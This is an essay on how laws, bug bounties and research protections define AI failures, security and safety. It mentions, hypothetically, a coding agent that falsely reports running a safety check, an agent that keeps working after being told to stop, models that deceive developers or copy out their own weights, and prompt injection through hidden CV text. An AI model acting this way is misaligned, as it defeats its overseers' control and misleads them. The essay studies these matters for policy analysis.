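But the practical explanation doesn't account for Case A, which is easy to repair. An engineer could put the return policy in the assistant's instructions, or have ordinary software check every promised deadline against it. Google's table still excludes all false answers in a user's own session, including those that would be easy to fix. The category is a quick but sometimes wrong guide to which reports a security team can use. Google's separate channel may handle those failures well, but a reporter can't tell from the table.

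Categories may also affect which failures people report, though nobody can count the reports that people decided not to send. A researcher who sees that jailbreaks are out of scope may not report one, even if it points to a fault in the surrounding software.

OpenAI now pays for reports of prompt injection when an attacker can take over an agent, even though prompt injection has no complete fix, so fixability alone can't explain its change of policy either. Agents that browse the web and act for their users have made the consequences worse, which is probably a large part of the reason. Having a separate "safety" programme also let OpenAI accept these reports without arguing over whether each one was a vulnerability. The new category was useful, but it came with staff to read the reports and money to pay for them.

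The available evidence favours the practical explanation, with the names also having a smaller effect in doubtful cases. A company could test this by taking its own reports of borderline failures, labelling a random half "vulnerability" and the rest "model error", and recording how long each took to reach an engineer. No company seems to have published such a test.

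## How do laws define these failures?

Companies choose which failures their bounties cover, but a law can require them to test for a failure or report it. Lawmakers took some terms from security, such as "red-teaming" and "vulnerabilities". They wrote others themselves, such as "critical safety incident", and these terms can mean different things in similar laws.

### The 2023 executive order

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order President Joe Biden signed in October, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its examples of flaws and vulnerabilities included harmful or discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. All three of the shop's failures count as flaws or vulnerabilities under this definition, and so does a model's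 poor French.

The order did not specify which of these examples were flaws and which were vulnerabilities. A careful reader could call a discriminatory answer a flaw and keep "vulnerability" for weaknesses that an adversary can use, but the wording also let readers call that answer a vulnerability. The order used the word differently a few paragraphs later, when it described models that could help people attack computers through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". In that phrase, "vulnerability" can only mean a security hole in software.

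The definition didn't require an adversary either. It described red teams as "most often" using adversarial methods and "often" working with developers. In *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this wording arguably covered bug bounties, automated scans and penetration tests (attempts by specialists to break into a system with its owner's permission). It cautioned agencies against treating such different methods as the same.

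CSET similarly warned regulators that a rule requiring red teaming would be "wide open for interpretation" if they treated red teaming as another name for AI testing and failed to agree on a definition. It wanted a shared definition that covered both safety and security.

The order gave a shared definition of red teaming that covered both, but two companies could still have met it with very different tests. Its reporting duty was narrower and required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-teaming results on particular subjects, including whether a model could find software vulnerabilities or copy itself. Such a list probably does more to make reports comparable than a better definition would.

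President Trump rescinded the order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in January 2025, and AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, now marks it as defunct. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses "vulnerabilities" in the older sense. It sets up a clearinghouse to find weaknesses in software and distribute patches for them. Because that order is about software, it is weak evidence that the government has rejected the wider meaning.

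### Mistakes and attacks in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both mistakes and attacks but treats them separately. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness here means coping with errors and faults, including those that arise when people use the system. Cybersecurity includes resisting "unauthorised third parties" who try to change how the system behaves by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

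A screening program has an accuracy problem if it invents a qualification for an applicant, and a cybersecurity problem if the applicant hides an instruction to it in white text on her CV. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is harder to apply to someone like the customer in case B, who is allowed to talk to the assistant but misuses it.

Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the measure used, in the accompanying instructions, but it sets no minimum accuracy. As with hallucination rates, a provider could report a lower error rate by counting unanswered questions in the total.

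Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out "adversarial testing" to find and reduce such risks. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. It doesn't define adversarial testing, though an annex gives red teaming as an example. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025, adds some detail. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red teaming is one of several ways to test for them, along with benchmarks and simulations.

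The same developers must report serious incidents. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

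As a safety engineer would expect, the definition starts from the harm, regardless of whether an adversary, a bad guess or a broken server caused it. The third item is much easier to meet than the others because it has no minimum severity.

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 15 does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

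### "Critical safety incidents" in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It covers only "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore counts as a systemic risk under EU law unless its developer shows otherwise, but falls outside the California law regardless of what it does.

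According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and death or bodily injury results. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has them can run the model.)
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
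- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be a serious crime if a person did it.

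These terms now mean something very different from what they mean in engineering. The first item on the list is a security breach that the law classes as a safety incident, and "cyberattack" now covers an act by the AI itself. These changes seem unlikely to confuse a developer's lawyers, because the law specifies which events it covers.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

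New York's RAISE Act originally required developers to disclose "safety incidents" within 72 hours, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. These included the theft or escape of a model's weights and a critical failure of its controls. An event counted even if it hurt nobody, as long as it was evidence of a greater risk of "critical harm".

The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, brought some key definitions closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It uses the term "critical safety incident", as a passage quoted by IRMI shows. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that it keeps the 72-hour rule. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. (Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.)

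The harm requirement that came with the extra word "critical" matters more than the word itself. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights and, as far as anyone knows, have hurt nobody with them. New York's original wording would have covered the theft if the theft showed a greater risk of critical harm. In California, the theft is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The Code's examples include "(self-)exfiltration" of weights, which covers both a thief taking the model and the model copying itself out.

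### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress spent much of 2026 rewriting the definition of a critical safety incident. A draft federal bill from June didn't require actual harm and left out models that deceive their developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Seven weeks later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced part of that draft as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

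The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, including the one involving a deceptive model. But it drops the condition of death or injury from two of them, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as an incident, and so would any "loss of control".

There is a good argument for this change, since an authority that hears about a stolen model only after somebody dies can't prevent the death. But removing the harm requirement makes the meaning of the remaining words matter much more. Suppose an engineer opens a file of weights on Monday, although her permission expired on Friday, or an AI agent keeps working for ten minutes after its supervisor tells it to stop. California's lawyers don't have to decide whether either event counts, because nobody was hurt. They would have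 to under the July bill, but its list of definitions doesn't include "loss of control". The summary from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), repeats the phrase without explaining it.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and two others have been proposed. None of the three is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Its sponsors had also promised incident reporting, in an outline accompanying *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman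 Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The bills would shift attention to different words. A regulator who approves models before release has to decide what makes a model too dangerous, and can do that before any incident. A court applying the SAFE AI Act's liability rule would need to decide which actions a developer intended, which is similar to the question alignment researchers ask. The rule could cover case C even though an outsider wrote the hidden instruction. An earlier bill from 2025 borrowed directly from alignment research. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it defines a term that covers "scheming behavior" along with loss of control and threats to infrastructure.

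Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. A developer could therefore face two or three definitions of a critical safety incident at once. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing California's emergency office to let developers follow federal reporting rules instead if those are equivalent or stricter.

### The shop's three failures

Suppose the shop sells in all these places and its assistant runs on another company's frontier model. The table shows how the main texts would treat the assistant's three failures. It includes two older bodies of law because they matter more to the shop's customers.

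| Text | A: invented refund rule | B: refund by persuasion | C: hidden text leaks data | Must anyone report it? | Does an adversary matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not covered: the assistant isn't high-risk and the harm is small | Same | Arguably a serious incident, since EU law protects personal data as a right | Not the shop, but possibly the model's developer | Not for serious incidents |
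| California and New York | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No | Only in some kinds of incident |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (proposal) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No | Only in some kinds of incident |
| EU and UK data protection law | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Usually the shop, within 72 hours | No |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Covered | Probably not | Not covered | No | Not in case A |

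Renaming the failures would change almost nothing in this table. Case A falls outside California's law whether it is called a hallucination, a fabrication or a safety failure, because the only damage was one customer's £80 loss. At $100 per customer, more than ten million customers would have to be misled to pass the law's $1 billion damage threshold, and the losses would also have to come from a single incident of a listed kind.

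SB 53's list includes conduct that would be "theft by false pretense" if a person did it. A person commits that crime only by knowingly deceiving someone, so if a model's false statements ever caused a billion dollars of damage, lawyers might have to argue about whether the model had lied or guessed.

The label matters most where an incident can be reportable without causing harm. California's fourth kind of incident depends on whether a model used "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls. Suppose a coding agent reports that it ran a safety check when it never did. If its developer classes the report as a hallucination, it may see nothing to disclose. If it classes the report as deception, and the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, it must disclose the incident within 15 days. The law exempts tests designed to provoke deception, which sensibly spares developers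 from reporting every successful red-team exercise. But it doesn't define "deceptive", and the developer is the first to judge whether its own model was.

An older law can avoid this kind of argument, as in Case C. EU and UK data protection law defines a personal data breach to include both accidental and unlawful disclosure. The shop must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. This duty is the same whether the hidden text was an attack, a prompt injection or somebody's forgotten test message.

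### A wrong answer about a funeral fare

The best-known ruling on a case like A uses none of the disputed terms. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after the journey. Moffatt applied after he flew and did not receive the reduction.

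Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal applied the law of negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the airline's statement was untrue and carelessly made, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

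Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

The tribunal found that the airline had not shown it took reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It could decide this without knowing why the answer was wrong, for example whether a language model had guessed it or an employee had typed an outdated rule into a script.

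A court that followed this reasoning would probably side with the customer in case A, who relied on the invented rule. The customer in case B would have a weaker claim. He had already missed his deadline when the assistant promised him the money, so he lost nothing by relying on the promise. He might argue instead that the promise was binding, in which case it would matter a great deal whether he had lied about the manager.

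This ruling does not bind other courts, and lawsuits are a poor measure of how often a system fails. On the earlier figures, a million conversations would cost 200 customers £80 each. If five of them sued and won, the shop would pay £400, and the other 195 would still have lost £15,600 in total. None of the newer AI laws would require the shop to disclose those losses.

### Broad terms and precise ones

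Supporters of broad terms argue that precise ones go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls AI "a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track", and prefers to start with transparency. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act, which would license private organisations to assess the largest developers. He thinks writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work, and prefers independent verifiers who are accountable for results. His group promotes such verifiers, so he is not neutral, but the history of Article 15 supports his view that fixed rules won't work.

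The European Commission proposed the first version of Article 15 in April 2021, more than a year before anyone used the name "prompt injection". The article lists particular attacks, such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, but not prompt injection. Its general wording about outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities still covers the hidden text in the applicant's CV, which a closed list from 2021 might have missed.

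*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that without agreed standards, regulators cannot set requirements, examiners cannot enforce them, and courts have more trouble deciding who is liable. It proposes published hazard levels for AI, each with its own safeguards, modelled on those for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It uses "hazard" much as a safety engineer would. Levels are harder to assign to models than to laboratories, because a laboratory's level depends largely on which germs it keeps, while a model's abilities often become clear only after testing.

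The FRONTIER Act's central standard illustrates the complaint about broad terms. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree. One might expect the model to speed up medical research and put the chance of a disaster at one in a million, while the other puts it at one in a thousand.

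Broad terms can be enforced in some settings. "Reasonable care" is a very broad term, but the tribunal applied it to Air Canada without difficulty. It had a complaint, evidence from both sides and time to decide. A developer with 15 days to report an incident has none of these and may face a penalty if it guesses wrong. Precise terms therefore suit reporting duties better, while broad ones suit liability and general duties of care.

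Precise wording can also make a bill harder to turn into law. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to report some incidents before anyone was hurt, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53's drafters had the earlier wording, so the bill's high threshold for harm was probably a compromise over how much to regulate rather than a misunderstanding of the word "safety".

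A law can also state a precise rule and schedule a review of it. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The July FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise, but not lower, its thresholds for computing power and money. Both provisions concern which companies the law covers and don't extend to "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques", so a developer unsure what those words mean will have to wait for a regulator's guidance or a court case.

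## Are people who test models for safety legally protected?

An outsider can get into legal trouble just for looking for failures without permission. Suppose two researchers in the United States test the shop's assistant. Ana opens two accounts and sends hidden text like the message in case C, to see whether the assistant will leak the address on one account to the other. Ben opens 40 accounts under invented names to see whether the assistant refuses refunds more often to customers whose names sound foreign. Two US rules protect good-faith research into a "security flaw or vulnerability". Ana is looking for a security flaw, but it would be a stretch to describe the flaw Ben is looking for that way.

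### What the two rules protect

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main law prosecutors use against computer crime, as Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* explains. It punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research.

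The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. Researchers must try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to promote the "security or safety" of that kind of device or service, or of its users. The definition mentions safety only as a purpose for the findings. Even if Ben's results made online shops fairer or safer, he would not have been testing for a security flaw.

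The other rule is Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress passed in 1998 with digital piracy in mind. It generally bans people from bypassing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software can be copyrighted, so the ban can apply to someone who breaks a program's encryption only to study it. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt particular uses, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption covers good-faith security research if the researcher lawfully acquired the device or has permission from the computer's owner or operator.

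The exemption's wording would matter most for a model inside a device. For example, a researcher who buys a smart speaker containing an encrypted speech model could rely on the exemption to break the encryption and look for ways a burglar might unlock the front door. She could not safely rely on it to check whether the model misunderstands Scottish accents, even though she would be breaking the same encryption.

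Ben's position is better than the definition suggests, because another part of the 2022 policy doesn't depend on the word "security". Under that part, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a federal charge, and neither is inventing accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites. Prosecutors are supposed to concentrate on people who had no authorisation at all, or who knowingly entered a part of the computer that was closed to them, such as other users' emails. Ana's test is closer to those cases than Ben's, so she needs the protection for security research more. Ben's risk would rise if the shop banned him and he came back, because the shop could then argue that he had no authorisation.

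Neither researcher is guaranteed legal protection. According to a law firm's analysis on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, the policy does not affect civil liability under the Act, so a company can still sue.

### The 2024 request

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for a new exemption covering research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, supported him, along with the Hacking Policy Council, OpenPolicy and a group of academic researchers. They wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement.

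The Hacking Policy Council first asked for an exemption for "alignment" research. The academics supporting the exemption preferred "trustworthiness", which they thought was more common and broader, and the council adopted it.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records the arguments for and against the exemption. The opponents were an app industry association, two organisations concerned with copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a group that filed as Joint Creators II. They complained that it could apply to "any computer under the sun", including Blu-ray players with AI features. They also said that the supporters had not shown which technical locks the researchers needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service.

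Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in support of the request, stressing the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness. The section's letter should reassure Ben a little, because prosecutors have to consult the section before they bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

### Why the Register refused

In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption because Section 1201 did not seem to be what was stopping the researchers. The Librarian followed her advice. Perlmutter called the research valuable and thought it probably didn't infringe copyright. She also accepted "AI trustworthiness research" as a category, because researchers used much the same methods whether they were testing for hate speech or bad financial advice.

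The supporters had described three barriers on services such as ChatGPT. Perlmutter considered whether getting past each one would count as circumvention.

- **Accounts.** Companies can ban researchers, who may then open new accounts. Stealing a password or breaking the login system could violate Section 1201, but most district courts have held that using a valid login does not, even without permission.
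- **Rate limits.** These block users who send too many requests too quickly. Researchers said they got around them partly by waiting longer between requests, which Perlmutter thought was closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it.
- **Safeguards.** These include filters, hidden instructions and the training that teaches a model to refuse. Perlmutter doubted that they control access to a work at all, since an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through. A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the system processes it like any other prompt.

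Perlmutter distinguished jailbreaking a model from jailbreaking a phone, for which Section 1201 already has an exemption. In her view, people who jailbreak models probably don't need one, because a prompt doesn't break into anything. Someone who saw only the shared word might expect the phone exemption to help people who jailbreak models.

One research team struggled to test Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts got the team's accounts suspended. Midjourney, an image generator, banned Reid Southen after he reported that it reproduced copyrighted images. He finished the project using two more accounts, but Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. These are real obstacles to research, but an exemption from copyright law would not have restored the accounts. Nobody had shown that Midjourney threatened Southen with a claim under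 Section 1201, or that any researcher had dropped a project because of that law.

The demand for examples was fair because the supporters had to prove their case, but examples are hard to find because researchers who decide against a project rarely publish anything about it. NTIA, the telecommunications agency that advises on these exemptions, gave more weight to academics' statements that the law discouraged them. It also argued that Section 1201 can still do harm where terms of service already apply, because breaking a contract may have milder consequences than breaking a federal law. A researcher might accept the loss of a $20 account but not the risk of a lawsuit under the copyright act.

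NTIA supported the exemption, although it agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits. It disagreed about prompts that make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The model's training is supposed to keep that text from users, so NTIA thought a prompt that extracts it does circumvent a technological measure. This is the supporters' best example, because the prompt extracts a particular text that was withheld from users. A model that writes a slur hasn't given anyone access to a withheld work. Perlmutter replied only that jailbreak prompts, as the supporters had described them, were unlikely to count as circumvention.

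### Would different words have won?

If the Register would not recommend a new exemption, NTIA asked her to read the existing one more broadly, so that a biased or discriminatory output could itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability". The same wording would then have covered Ben's test as well as Ana's, without a change to the regulation.

Perlmutter declined. Nobody had asked to expand the security exemption through the proper procedure, and she wasn't sure the evidence would have been enough if they had. The broader reading would also have helped the researchers little, because the exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, and they wanted to test other companies' servers without permission. Ana would have the same problem if she needed the exemption to test the shop's assistant.

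So a new word probably would not have changed the result. The supporters lost even though they got the Register to consider "trustworthiness" research as a category. NTIA wanted to drop the requirement for a lawfully acquired device or permission, which would have been a bigger change than any redefinition of "vulnerability". Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about dropping it, citing the risk of abuse and the cost to companies, which pay for the computing behind every prompt and might cut back their free services.

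The refusal may even have helped researchers. Perlmutter warned that an unnecessary exemption could imply that everyone outside it was breaking the law. Her report gives Ben an official statement that jailbreak prompts and extra accounts probably don't violate Section 1201. But that statement is an opinion based on what she called a thin record, and a court could disagree.

### The safe harbour proposal

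Some of the academics behind the request had already asked the companies for protection. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", a commitment by companies to protect good-faith researchers who follow agreed rules. More than 100 people signed an open letter in support. The legal part was a promise not to sue researchers, and a separate technical part would protect their accounts, for example by having independent reviewers approve projects. The proposal stated that legal protection alone would not stop suspensions, and Perlmutter later quoted that sentence against the exemption.

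A policy brief on the proposal from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, says that the team assessed seven leading developers and that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or suspensions. In a talk on the same work, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the lead author added that researchers may fear for their chances of a job at the companies they criticise; changing copyright law would not address that fear.

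In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to the government, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers, but that AI safety researchers have no such support. Companies do have a practical reason to suspend researchers' accounts, because a prompt that asks for a phishing email looks the same whether a researcher or a fraudster typed it. Independent reviewers could help companies tell the two apart, though somebody would have to pay for the reviews, and unknown researchers might wait longest.

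Company policies often repeat the government's vocabulary. IBM's safe harbour policy (2025) protects testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability" in nearly the Justice Department's words. The government's definition requires researchers to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and IBM's also requires them to avoid harm to IBM. A security researcher can usually meet this added requirement by reporting a flaw privately, but someone whose research is meant to produce public evidence of bias may damage the company's reputation by publishing it.

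CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing done only to find a reportable vulnerability. OpenAI selects outside red teamers by application, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year. It has since opened a public bounty for safety issues that are not security vulnerabilities, but a bounty mainly helps people whose findings fall within the categories it lists.

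### HackerOne's promise

HackerOne had asked the Justice Department to explain how the 2022 policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". In January 2026 the company introduced its own Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to make limited exceptions to restrictive terms of service. They also promise to support researchers if somebody else sues them over authorised work.

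The AI framework is separate from HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research. According to HackerOne's help page, the framework covers tests of unintended outputs, safety bypasses and a model's general behaviour, so Ben would not have to describe biased refunds as a vulnerability. But companies have to opt in to it, while the security safe harbour is on by default for new programmes. If the shop joined HackerOne and kept the defaults, it would promise not to sue Ana over good-faith security research but make no such promise to Ben about his tests.

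It is unclear how many companies have made that choice. Adopters get a badge on their programme's page, but the announcement did not name any. It mentioned Anthropic only as one of several organisations that use HackerOne.

A company can remove much of the legal risk of research on its own systems by giving permission, whatever it calls the research. Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on whether access was authorised, and Section 1201 defines circumvention as bypassing a measure "without the authority of the copyright owner". GitHub, for example, tells security researchers in its bounty programme that it considers their work authorised under both laws, and it waives its own claims under Section 1201.

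But GitHub cannot waive anybody else's claims, and HackerOne's framework covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The shop's assistant runs on another company's model, so if the shop adopted the framework, Ben would have the shop's permission but no promise from the model's developer. The shop's promise wouldn't bind a prosecutor either, although it would make it much harder to argue that Ben had no authorisation. The framework also wouldn't protect a researcher who tested a company that had refused to adopt it, even though that company may be the one that most needs testing.

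### The next rulemaking

The U.S. Copyright Office is now considering exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030. The deadline for petitions was in August 2026, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have challenged, so the exemption for security research should continue. *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* says the office has sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. It doesn't list the classes, so it doesn't show whether anyone has again requested an exemption for AI research. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March.

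Another complaint about suspended accounts would probably fail for the same reasons as in 2024. A researcher would have a much stronger case if she had lawfully acquired the smart speaker but had given up testing it for accent errors because the law barred her from breaking its encryption. The word "security" in the existing exemption would be the actual obstacle for her.

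## What changes when an institution or a translator replaces "safety" with "security"?

The British government's plans for advanced AI once included tests for bias like Ben's. When the government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it wanted the institute to study biased models along with cyberattacks and weapons. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and his department announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias. The institute kept studying whether people could lose control of advanced models, although "safety" describes that problem at least as well as "security" does.

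### The old plan and the new remit

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas that the first tests would probably cover:

- help that a model could give to people planning cyberattacks or seeking weapons
- effects on society, including manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- how well a system's safeguards and security hold up
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

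It added that "Both AI safety and security are in scope." In its launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was addressing through other schemes.

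In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle claimed that these were "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which included bias and discrimination in one of its four areas. The claim could still fairly describe how the staff had spent their time, which the plan doesn't show.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, objected to the narrower scope. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he worried that it would leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and said it was unclear whether anyone else would do the work. Kyle's main answer was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people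 developing ways to reduce bias. But developing remedies is a different job from testing the newest models, which the AI Security Institute was better placed to do because AI companies gave it access.

Khlaaf (2025), by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more concerned with rigour. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the UK AI Security Institute, which had partnered with a defence laboratory, might investigate the dangers of using these models in defence, but worried that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear the models before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted evaluations to be independent of industry partnerships and to meet the standards of safety-critical engineering.

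The institute is still far from that kind of independence. It has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, which still calls it the "AI Safety Institute", cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. This reliance on goodwill didn't result from the change of name and would remain if the old name were restored.

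It is also hard to blame the word "security" for the loss of the work on bias, because the government changed the institute's name and remit together. A minister could have dropped bias from a Safety Institute or kept it in a Security Institute. But the new name probably made the decision easier to explain, because saying "we don't study discrimination" is much more awkward for a safety body than for one that sounds like part of the defence establishment.

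### Security for whom?

Kyle was talking about national security, which protects a country, so he used "security" slightly differently from computer specialists. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon may have bypassed its safeguards, but the people in danger are members of the public. A country can also be threatened without a human enemy.

This helps explain why loss of control remained a concern after the institute's name changed. Kyle ended his letter by citing the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In an October 2025 speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, described AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" as a potential future risk and named the institute among the organisations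 that should be thinking about it. Two months later a minister, Narayan (2025), told Parliament that the institute's role was to build an evidence base on such risks.

Some campaigners against dangerous AI have also adopted the word "security". In an article on the campaign group ControlAI, Fortune (2026) quotes a supporter of tighter controls who wants superintelligent AI "formally recognized as a national and global security threat". A guest commentary published by RUSI, a defence and security think tank, makes the same demand of the British government. Most researchers call these concerns AI safety, but the people raising them seem to have concluded, perhaps correctly, that ministers pay more attention to security.

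### What the institute has done since

| Subject | 2023 plan | February 2025 remit | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Included | Main focus | Tests of how well open models can hack |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Set aside | Left to other schemes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Included | Not mentioned | Large experiments, published in *Science* |
| Loss of control | Included | Mentioned as a future risk | A main subject of a 2026 letter to the prime minister |

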